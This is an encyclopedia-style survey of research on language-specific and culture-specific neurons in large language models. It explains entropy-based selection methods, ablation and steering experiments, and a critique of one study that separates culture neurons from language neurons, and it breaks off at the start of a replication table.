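# Culture-Specific and Language-Specific Neurons in Language Models

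## Neurons, layers and the meaning of "culture" in these studies

Language-specific neurons are units inside a large language model that are active far more often on text in one language than in others. Culture-specific neurons are units that respond more to one culture than to others, or contribute more to answers about it. Researchers described language-specific neurons in 2024. Since 2025, several groups have looked for culture-specific neurons to find out where a model stores information about a people's habits and whether an engineer could change that information without damaging the model's language ability.

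In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask at what age children start preschool. They ask about both China and the United States, in both Chinese and English. If a neuron is active on the Chinese question about China, it may be responding to the Chinese words or to the subject of China. Only the crossed versions, in Chinese about the United States and in English about China, can distinguish between the two.

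Models learn language and culture together. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), the language of a question shifts the cultural setting of the answer. After the researchers translated every answer into English, a second model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language. But language is an unreliable cue to culture. In *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how models understand emotions across cultures, GPT-4's accuracy on Hindi prompts was 21% higher when the prompt also named the country.

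### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the running internal state, and passes this through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the running state and leave what was there in place. In the notation of Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified:

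hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the state after layer l, aₗ is the output of the attention block and fₗ is the output of the MLP block. Each layer only adds to the state, so layer 30 can still use information that layer 5 wrote. The location of a piece of knowledge can therefore mean either the layer that writes it or the layer that uses it.

Most recent models have an MLP block with three matrices, the gate projection G, the up projection U and the down projection D. For an input x the block computes

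f = D · [ act(G·x) × (U·x) ]

where × multiplies two lists entry by entry, and act is a fixed function that lets positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. G and U each turn x into a longer list of numbers. D turns the product of the two lists back into something the size of the running state. Each entry of the longer list multiplies one column of D, so it controls how much of one fixed vector the block adds to the state.

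These studies call such an entry a neuron, though they differ on the details. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use the gate value after the activation function. Yamamoto and colleagues also count gate neurons, because the gate and up values at one position scale the same column of D. They add the individual dimensions of the query, key and value vectors, which the attention block uses to work out what to bring in from other tokens. Ying and colleagues leave the gate out of their formula and count the entries of the up projection after activation. The counts are large under any definition. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and Namazifard and Galke pick out the most selective 1%, or 4,588 neurons.

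A neuron usually counts as active on a token when its value is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this convention for ignoring how negative values vary between languages.

Layer 16 is halfway up a model with 32 layers but only a third of the way up one with 48. Comparing layers across models therefore requires relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. "Middle layers" are those with a relative depth of around one half.

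### Switching neurons off

A neuron can be active on Persian text without affecting the model's output. To test whether the chosen neurons have an effect, researchers use ablation, or masking, in which they set the neurons' activations to zero while the model runs and check what gets worse.

Removing enough neurons harms any model, so a careful study also ablates an equal number of neurons chosen at random. When Yamamoto and colleagues zeroed 4,268 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, fell from 64.4% to an average of 55.8% over ten draws. However, even a good random control matches only the number of neurons, so a method that happens to pick unusually active neurons will do more damage than a random draw, whatever those neurons encode.

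The studies measure damage in two ways. Namazifard and Galke use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better, and a perplexity of 10 means that its uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues mostly use accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

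Perplexity and accuracy need not agree, because perplexity averages over every token, and many tokens are grammar and common words. A neuron that helps with Danish word endings could affect perplexity a good deal, while one that helps recall what Danish children eat at school would barely affect it. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Google's gemma-3-4b further on text in 32 languages. Average perplexity in those languages improved from 10.19 to 7.20, but accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell in all five language families, including from 71.9% to 61.9% among the Slavic languages. So if one study finds culture neurons with perplexity and another with accuracy, they may have found different things. Yamamoto and colleagues list the choice of measure among the possible reasons why their neurons lie in different layers from those of Namazifard and Galke.

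### What counts as a culture

The field has no agreed definition of culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) describes the term's use in language technology as broad and often inconsistent, and reports that cultural groups are most often defined by national borders. Yamamoto and colleagues also treat each country as a culture.

Ying and colleagues pair each language with one country or region. Spanish is paired with Spain, Persian with Iran, and Sundanese with West Java. They leave out Mexico, although the benchmark they build on covers it, and they acknowledge that using a single setting per language is a limitation.

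Namazifard and Galke define the culture of a text by the dataset it comes from. Their collection, MUREL, groups 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens under six headings: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, poetry, dialect samples, data on politeness, and survey items rewritten as statements. One of these statements is the German for "Family is important in my life". Only the words are German, so a neuron that is active on it may be responding to the language rather than the culture. The definition therefore mixes culture with language, which the study aims to separate, so Namazifard and Galke subtract the language-specific neurons afterwards.

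### Knowledge, norms and values

"Cultural content" covers at least three things, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

Cultural knowledge is knowledge of how people in a place live, such as what children eat at school. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests it with 52,600 question-and-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. One of its question templates is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 human-written questions about 45 countries and regions, on topics from food to greetings.

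The right answer to a multiple-choice question in CulturalBench can sometimes be guessed from its association with the country's name. Chiu and colleagues ignored the questions and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, using a standard numerical measure of similarity. This method scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A neuron that only links chopsticks with China could therefore raise a model's score, and ablating it would look like a loss of cultural knowledge. The harder version of the benchmark makes the model judge each of the four options true or false and gives credit only if all four judgements are right.

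Norms are rules about what is polite or acceptable. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2,600 short scenes of etiquette from 75 countries, and the model has to judge whether a character's action was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In one scene, a dinner guest finishes everything on the plate to show how good the meal was. For Egypt the correct answer is "unacceptable", because leaving a little food signals abundance and appreciation. The model must know the rule and also apply it to the scene. Applying it is difficult even when the rule is in the prompt, where the best models in the original tests scored below 82%, compared with more than 95% for people.

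Values are what people consider important or right, and researchers measure them with surveys. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 20 million prediction tasks built from the World Values Survey, which surveyed 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories. A typical item asks how important leisure time is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 4. Unlike a factual question about school lunches, this one has no correct answer, so Yamamoto and colleagues score a model by how far its prediction is from the most common answer in a country.

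The boundaries between the three are not sharp. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies BLEnD and CulturalBench as tests of knowledge and NormAd as a test of preference. Yamamoto and colleagues treat NormAd as a test of both knowledge and values, which seems closer to what the task requires.

### What a country label leaves out

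BLEnD's data show how much people grouped under one label can disagree. Five people from the same place answered each question, and the most popular answer received 3.16 votes on average. These questions were about snacks and sports, where one might expect more consensus than about religion or authority. The World Values Survey also records each respondent's education level and whether they live in an urban or rural area. WorldValuesBench lets a model take these details into account, but a country-level score omits them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) notes that its own training data, with one answer per country, compress internal disagreement into a single label.

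*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture in language technology and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture. In 28% of the papers, researchers conceded that their stand-in was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

A language label would be no better. North and South Korea share a language, but GPT-4's scores on BLEnD questions about the two differed by almost 32 points. Country labels can also separate places that have much in common. The closest match in answers between any two places in BLEnD was between Indonesia and West Java, a province of Indonesia.

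This limits what neuron studies can show about culture. An "Iran neuron" selected with BLEnD helps a model give the answers of a handful of Iranian annotators. Such a neuron is worth finding, but those answers represent much less than Iranian culture as a whole.

### The claim about inherited culture

Continued pretraining produces a language-adapted derivative by training a finished base model further on a large body of new text, here in a national language. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) explains that the base model is usually already highly capable and centred on English. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a current example, in which developers continued the pretraining of two Nemotron 3 models from the American company NVIDIA to improve their performance in Southeast Asian languages, while trying to preserve their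 reasoning and coding skills. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which works on Thai, calls such base models "sovereign-adapted".

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that a national model's cultural defaults come from the original pretraining data and that a new label does not change them. The paper states this view clearly but gives little evidence for it. It measures how many tokens different languages need, and its argument is mostly about fine-tuning on small amounts of data. Câmara also declares a conflict of interest as the founder of a company that develops language models.

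Research on neurons and layers seems to offer the missing mechanism. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: Cultural content lies in the middle layers, which the model uses for all its languages.

Premise 2: Continued pretraining on a national language barely changes those layers.

Premise 3: Whatever continued pretraining does not change, the derivative inherits from its base.

Conclusion: The adapted model keeps the cultural content of its foreign base.

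Premise 1 treats cultural content as one thing in one place. If norms or values are in a different place from knowledge, the argument covers only part of what people mean by culture. Researchers disagree about the location of even the neurons found so far. Namazifard and Galke report upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues report shallow to middle ones.

The word "barely" in Premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean that the weights change little, or that the changes have little effect on the model's behavior. A small change in weights can have a large effect on answers, so evidence for the first reading does not establish the second.

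Premise 3 is trivially true of the weights, but not of behaviour. A middle layer works on what earlier layers have written to the running state, and later layers use what it adds. If training alters the layers on either side, an untouched middle layer can therefore receive different inputs and contribute to different answers. A derivative can keep what it inherited and also learn something new. A Thai model, for example, might retain all the information its base had about American school lunches while gaining more about Thai ones.

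## How language-specific neurons are found and what they do

Most studies find language-specific neurons with language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. The method needs only ordinary text in several languages and a count of how often each neuron is active on it. Namazifard and Galke later applied the same calculation to cultures and called it CAPE.

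### The entropy method

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model, in up to seven languages. For every neuron and every language k they recorded the activation probability:

pₖ = share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is above zero

Dividing each probability by the sum over all L languages gives shares that add up to one:

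sₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)

The LAPE score is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s_L ln s_L)

The score is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln L, if the neuron is equally active in all L languages.

Suppose there are six languages, and a neuron is active on 40% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five. The probabilities add up to 0.50, so the shares are 0.8 for Chinese and 0.04 for each other language. The entropy is 0.18 + 5 × 0.13, or about 0.82 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron equally active on all six languages scores ln 6, or about 1.79. A neuron active on 60% of both Chinese and Japanese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other four languages scores about 0.97, so a low score can also mean that two languages share a neuron.

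Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but they also require a minimum level of activity. Without that minimum, a neuron active on 0.4% of Chinese tokens and 0.02% of the others would score the same 0.82 as the neuron above, although it is rarely active. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model. The neuron above, active on 40% of Chinese tokens, would fail it. A neuron is assigned to every language in which it passes the threshold.

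In LLaMA-2-70B, this procedure selected about 23,000 neurons. English had only 836, while each of the six other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer neurons of its own.

Another possibility is that LAPE's cut-off at zero makes it overlook English neurons. If a neuron's activation is always positive but much higher on Chinese text, LAPE gives it the maximum score, which marks it as least language-specific. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* instead compares the full range of activation values and selects neurons whose ranges for different languages barely overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, neutralising the English neurons found this way increased the model's average loss per token on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats, while neutralising LAPE's English neurons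 had no measurable effect. Averaged over seven languages, the damage per neuron was 4.9 times that for LAPE's neurons. The small number of English neurons LAPE finds is therefore at least partly a product of the method.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages are compared. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Tang and colleagues' study overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters. If the study had left out Japanese, those neurons would have looked purely Chinese.

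### Ablating and boosting the neurons

Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B general questions in six languages and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while ablating random neurons left it at 4.18. Ablating the French neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 and also lowered the score for Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29.

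This result did not hold in *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), which ran a similar test on the much smaller LLaMA2-7B. The model's scores for Chinese answers rose slightly, from 2.37 to 2.67, after the LAPE neurons were ablated. Its Chinese was already poor, so ablation could not lower the scores much.

Boosting has a clearer effect. When Tang and colleagues raised a model's Indonesian neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. The quality score of the answers rose only slightly, from 4.16 to 4.28.

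Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, reached similar results at about the same time with a different method. They ranked neurons by how well their average activation on a text predicted whether the text was in a given language, and selected the 1,000 best positive and 1,000 best negative predictors. They then fixed these neurons at their typical values for that language and had the model generate text without a prompt. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, the average share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88%. In Llama2-7B it rose only from 15% to 36%. The negative predictors sometimes mattered a great deal. In BLOOM-1.7B, another multilingual model, fixing only the positive predictors for Chinese produced Chinese text 1% of the time, while fixing only the negative ones did so 89% of the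 time. LAPE would tend to miss a neuron that is silent on Chinese and active on every other language, because the neuron's activity is spread over many languages.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of such control in *Language Arithmetics*, using LAPE on 21 languages. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", while switching off the neurons of the question's language and adding the average activations of a different target language. With the 5% most selective neurons, 55.4% of answers came out in the target language, compared with 43.3% when they added the target activations without switching anything off. Languages with plenty of training data, such as Japanese and German, were easier to force the model to answer in than rarer ones. When they switched off only the English neurons, the model answered some English questions in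 Spanish, French or Russian. When they switched off the neurons of more major languages, it answered in others, such as Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie et al., 2025) reports success rates above 90%, but with a more lenient measure. Boosting the neurons counts as a success if it makes the target-language answer more probable relative to the original-language answer, even if the model would still write the original one.

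### Where the neurons lie

In LLaMA-2-70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues also found them mainly in the first and last few layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the neurons are in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the early layers.

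Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data might explain the change. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also reports a concentration in the final layers and links it to instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama-3.1 model in *Language Arithmetics* was a base model.

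Early layers may process language even if they lack language-specific neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move internal states between the regions that different languages occupy. Many of these neurons serve several languages, so LAPE would exclude them.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few learned features, each meant to stand for one thing. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied a version of LAPE to about two million features of Llama-3.2-1B. They found 540 specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early to middle layers. Counting active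 features identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language classifier.

In *LangFIR* (2026), removing two features per language at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B worsened predictions in that language and hardly affected the others. The effect was generally larger in later layers. English was again the exception, with almost no change.

These studies show where selective units lie, but not when the model settles on a language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence. If this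 works just as well, the state must supply a language rather than the sentence's content.

In gemma-3-4b, copying a state from a translation into English began to switch the output to English at around layer 16 of 34, and it made no difference which sentence the state came from. One layer later, the matching sentence began to do better. The same happened in a reading-comprehension test, where accuracy jumped from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the matching state, but stayed near chance with the wrong one. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, appeared only at layer 24. The order was the same in two other models, as these relative depths show:

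| Model | Switch to English | Content | Closely related target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The last column is the least certain because in Gemma at most 12% of outputs switched between close relatives. The method also shows the layer at which information is available at the last token, which may be later than the layer that computed it.

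Still, the results for Llama-3.1-8B can be compared with those of Gurgurov and colleagues, who studied the same model. Content is available at layer 14, before most of the language-specific neurons. This fits the common view that the middle layers process meaning in a form shared across languages, and it suggests that most of these neurons help put an answer into words rather than find it.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce Gemma's switch to English by changing selected sparse features. Copying whole states put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but changing the features left the share at 0% to 5%. A feature that reliably indicates a language may therefore have little influence on which language the model writes in.

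### Script, output language or knowledge

A neuron that is active on Hindi may be responding to the language or to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet and running LAPE again. For most languages, fewer than 30% of the neurons identified with either script were identified with both. The romanised text also did not activate the English neurons. The larger models could translate romanised text fairly well, so these results were not due to a failure to understand it.

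Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, the sets of neurons found with the original and shuffled text often overlapped by more than 70%. So the neurons depend more on the tokens than on grammar that relies on word order.

Script alone cannot explain language-specific neurons, because French, German and Spanish use nearly the same alphabet and still have their own. These neurons probably respond to common words and word pieces. Swedish and Danish, which have many words and word pieces in common, share 290 of the roughly 400 language-specific neurons that each has in Llama-3.1-8B. A "Hindi neuron" is thus largely a neuron for Hindi in its usual script. For culture studies, subtracting language-specific neurons therefore removes sensitivity to the written form of a language, but perhaps not everything else the model associates with it.

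The forcing experiments show that the neurons also influence the choice of output language. An example from Tang and colleagues suggests that little else may change. They asked LLaMA-2-70B, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Everest. When they turned off the Chinese neurons, the model still described an excited climber at the top, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

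If the neurons also held knowledge, ablating them should lower exam scores. Le and Li tested this with LLaMA2-7B on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese and a reading test in Vietnamese. They ablated neurons chosen by LAPE, at random, and by their own method, which selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's output. The table gives accuracy in percent after ablating the neurons selected for each test's language.

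| Neurons ablated | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Le and Li's method | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Ablating the LAPE neurons lowered scores less than ablating random ones in all three languages. The Chinese and Vietnamese scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had limited room to fall, but the English result is hard to explain if LAPE neurons store much knowledge. Ablating Le and Li's neurons did more damage, though not for Chinese, and the damage was less specific to one language. Ablating their Vietnamese set also cut the English exam score to 35.2%, which suggests that neurons that matter for answering questions in one language matter in others too.

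How researchers rank neurons can change which language appears to have its own neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared Chinese and English in a range of models. Ranking neurons by their contribution to the output reliably localised only Chinese. Ranking them by activation strength localised English in seven of nine models.

Mondal and colleagues also found that neurons can be active for a language without being very useful for tasks in it. They trained Llama 3.1 on tasks in English and then tested it in other languages. On XNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered accuracy only slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu. They conclude that zeroing these neurons increases perplexity but does not worsen performance on tasks. Their results on XQuAD, where the model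 has to give an answer from a passage, fit this conclusion less well. Exact matches fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. One plausible reason is that XQuAD requires an answer in the target language, while XNLI requires only a label.

They mainly tested whether boosting these neurons could help a model apply what it had learned in English to other languages, and found that it could not. Setting the neurons to their average values for the target language raised XNLI scores by less than one point at best, and in Chinese it reduced exact matches on XQuAD from 56% to 10%. Training only the language-specific neurons did no better than training random ones.

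Gurgurov and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They add to activations instead of overwriting them, which preserves more of the original information, and they do not train the model on the task first. They report modest gains or no change for most language pairs, with more consistent benefits in translation and question answering than in reading comprehension and XNLI. Their results show that overwriting activations was part of the problem, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons carry knowledge between languages, because the gains are most consistent where the model has to write in the target language.

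Rahmanisa and colleagues tested knowledge more directly, using factual questions in many languages. Boosting the neurons specific to a question's language raised accuracy by an average of only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points across six models, and boosting another language's neurons usually lowered it. Neurons that several languages share may be better candidates for cross-lingual transfer. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) proposes using them to choose an intermediate language through which a model can handle a rarer one.

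## Selecting culture neurons by activation and subtracting language neurons

Ablating language-specific neurons mostly damages a model's wording and barely lowers its exam scores, so its knowledge of Denmark or Iran probably lies mostly elsewhere. To find this knowledge, Namazifard and Galke applied the entropy method twice, once to text in different languages and once to text from different cultures. They then excluded the language neurons from the culture neurons and called the remainder "pure" culture neurons. They report that more than half of all culture neurons are pure and that ablating them does considerable damage. However, when Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure, the pure neurons they found had almost no effect.

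### How the method works

To find the language neurons, Namazifard and Galke ran LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. To find the culture neurons, they used their MUREL collection, which has 10.8 million (Persian) to 19.9 million (German) tokens per culture. MUREL follows an existing taxonomy with three branches. "Ideational elements" include idioms, irony, moral rules and fairy tales; "linguistic elements" include dialects and slang; and "social elements" include family roles, ways of refusing or apologising, and differences between demographic groups. They used 10 million tokens per culture for selection and a separate 100,000 per culture for testing.

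Culture activation probability entropy (CAPE) is LAPE with cultures in place of languages. It measures how evenly a neuron's activation probability is spread across the six cultures' texts, on a scale from 0 to about 1.79 (ln 6). The 1% of neurons with the lowest scores count as culture-specific.

The paper defines a culture's neurons as those with a CAPE score at or below a threshold. Taken literally, this definition gives every culture the same neurons, because the score measures how selective a neuron is but not which culture it is selective for. LAPE avoids this problem by using an activity threshold to decide which languages a neuron belongs to. Namazifard and Galke write that they follow established methodology and that some neurons belong to several cultures, so they presumably assigned neurons the same way.

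The last step is a subtraction of one set from another. If C(m) contains the neurons of culture m and L(k) those of its associated language k, the pure culture neurons are

P(m) = C(m) \ L(k)

where the backslash means "without". A neuron on both the Danish culture list and the Danish language list is a "compound" neuron, and one on the culture list alone is a pure Danish culture neuron. The formula removes only the associated language. A neuron on the lists for Danish culture and the German language would therefore still count as pure.

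### The reported results

Namazifard and Galke applied the method to four base models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. They included Llama-2, whose training data are mostly English, for comparison with the three multilingual models. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Persian and Danish had more culture neurons and more language neurons than English.

They then set each group of neurons to zero and measured perplexity on the MUREL test texts. In Llama-3.1-8b, perplexity on a culture's texts rose most when they ablated all of that culture's neurons. Ablating only the pure ones had the next largest effect, about 76.3% as large. Perplexity on the other cultures' texts hardly changed, and ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. The other three models showed similar patterns.

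This does not mean that the pure neurons hold 76.3% of the model's cultural knowledge. Effects on perplexity do not simply add up, so ablating the compound neurons alone might account for more or less than the remaining 23.7%. In Llama-3.1-8b, ablating the pure culture neurons did more damage than ablating the language neurons. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the pure neurons are not just weaker language neurons, which would be expected to do less damage when ablated, although the choice of texts could also explain the result.

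Both language and culture neurons lie mainly in the upper layers, though Llama-2 also has a smaller peak near the bottom. The pure culture neurons are concentrated in the same layers as the language neurons, but in smaller numbers. Namazifard and Galke write in their introduction that many cultural representations lie in regions distinct from those for language. This is true of the lists of neurons, because the subtraction removes any overlap, but not of the layers.

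In their August 2025 preprint, Namazifard and Galke state that culture neurons can be modulated independently of language neurons. In the version published in December 2025, they changed this to "largely independently".

### Each culture in its own language

The method would be more convincing if MUREL contained texts about Denmark in Persian and texts about Iran in Danish, but it seems to contain few or none. Namazifard and Galke chose six languages based on geography, language family and available data, and used each to represent one culture. They report the size of each culture's collection under a language code, and their sample survey statement is in German. Their sources include Danish idioms, German fairy tales, Russian idioms and classical Chinese poems. A few datasets may be exceptions, but texts from Danish culture are generally in Danish.

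Any neuron that responds to Danish words will therefore look like a neuron for Danish culture. The small effects on other cultures do not distinguish the two, because the other cultures' texts are also in other languages. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ablated language-specific neurons. Separating culture from language therefore depends entirely on the subtraction.

The method subtracts language neurons from culture neurons, but the two lists come from different kinds of text. Wikipedia articles rarely contain direct address, jokes or apologies, while MUREL contains dialogue, proverbs and verse. A neuron that responds to the Danish words for "you" might therefore be active often enough in MUREL to count as a culture neuron but too rarely in Wikipedia to count as a language neuron. The method would then classify it as a pure culture neuron, although it responds to ordinary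 Danish grammar.

The difference in genre could also explain why ablating the pure neurons did more damage than ablating the language neurons. Namazifard and Galke selected the culture neurons on the same kind of text they used for the test, but selected the language neurons on Wikipedia. This gave the culture neurons an advantage unrelated to culture. Genre may also differ between cultures. If the Chinese texts contain more poetry than the Danish ones, a neuron that responds to poetry will look like a Chinese culture neuron.

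The subtraction could also remove culture neurons by mistake. Danish Wikipedia has many articles about Danish towns, politicians and food, so a neuron that responds to these subjects could end up on the list of Danish-language neurons and be removed.

The reported ablations measure perplexity only on MUREL. A useful check would be to ablate the pure Danish neurons and measure perplexity on Danish Wikipedia. If perplexity rose as much there as on the MUREL texts, the neurons would probably help process Danish in general.

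### Neurons just outside the cut

The subtraction treats a neuron as either language-specific or not, although selectivity is a matter of degree. Suppose that a score of 0.93 marks the lowest 1% in both rankings, and that a neuron behaves as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Wikipedia | MUREL |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Danish tokens | 60% | 60% |
| Active on tokens in each of the other five languages | 4% | 3.5% |
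| Entropy score | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| In the lowest 1%? | No | Yes |

The neuron responds to Danish almost identically in both collections. But because of a half-percentage-point difference in its activity in the other languages, it just misses the cutoff for language and just passes the cutoff for culture, so it counts as a pure culture neuron.

Nobody knows how many of the pure neurons are like this one. Even if CAPE measured only language, lists from two different samples of text would not match perfectly, so the subtraction would leave some neurons. To find out how many, one could run CAPE on ordinary news articles in the six languages and subtract the Wikipedia neurons. If about half of the neurons remained, the figure of 56.7% would mean very little. One could also subtract the 5% most language-selective neurons instead of the top 1% and see how many pure neurons remain.

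LAPE's cut-off at zero also makes it miss some language neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives examples of neurons whose values are mostly negative in every language but have a different distribution in one of them. CAPE has the same cut-off, so it would normally miss these neurons too. However, if the style of the MUREL texts pushed a neuron's values above zero in that one language, the neuron would enter the culture list, and subtraction would not remove it because it would not be in the language list.

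Yamamoto and colleagues raise the more basic objection that culture, unlike language, does not show in every token. A Danish recipe is entirely in Danish, but only a few of its words may be specific to Danish food. This is a serious problem because of the activity threshold, which in LLaMA-2-70B required a neuron to be active on about half of all tokens in a language. A neuron that responds to the names of Danish dishes would fall far below that. If CAPE uses a similar threshold, the neurons it selects must be active on a large share of all tokens, including commas and the Danish word for "and". If it uses no threshold, it will select many rarely active neurons, whose scores are mostly noise.

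Such a neuron could still be related to culture, because attention can carry a passage's topic to every later token, so the neuron might stay active throughout a text about Denmark. But when the text is also in Danish, the simpler explanation is that the neuron responds to the language.

### Findings that follow from the definition

Several of the reported numbers depend more on the definition than on the models. The totals are one example:

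| Model | Layers | MLP neurons, as reported | Neurons per layer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 32 | 352,256 | 11,008 | 3,523 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 32 | 458,752 | 14,336 | 4,588 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 28 | 100,352 | 3,584 | 1,004 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 737,280 | 15,360 | 7,373 |

The last column is 1% of the reported neurons, not an estimate of how many culture neurons a model has. The method would select 1% even if someone sorted the texts into six groups at random, so the list itself is not evidence for culture neurons, and only the ablations can provide such evidence.

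Qwen2.5-7b has far fewer selected neurons because Namazifard and Galke count only 3,584 per layer, a quarter of the number in Llama-3.1-8b. This looks like a mistake, because 3,584 is the width of Qwen's running state, and an MLP block is usually several times wider. Qwen3-14B, from the same family, has about twice as many parameters, but Yamamoto and colleagues count 696,320 MLP neurons in it, almost seven times the total implied by 3,584 per layer. If the count for Qwen2.5-7b is wrong, the selected neurons are well below 1% of the true total, and the results for this model are not comparable with the others.

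Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neurons shared by all six cultures, which they take as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method could hardly have found any. If a neuron must be active on at least half of a culture's tokens to be assigned to that culture, then a neuron assigned to all six is active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in each, and its CAPE score is at least 1.73 out of a maximum of 1.79. A score that high makes it one of the least selective neurons, and the method keeps only the most selective 1%. Yamamoto and colleagues, who select neurons by their contribution to answers, report thousands of neurons that serve many cultures.

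### The failed replication

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated both LAPE and CAPE with the original code and the MUREL texts. They used gemma-3-12b-it, the instruction-tuned version of the Gemma model in the original study. They found the following numbers of neurons:

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
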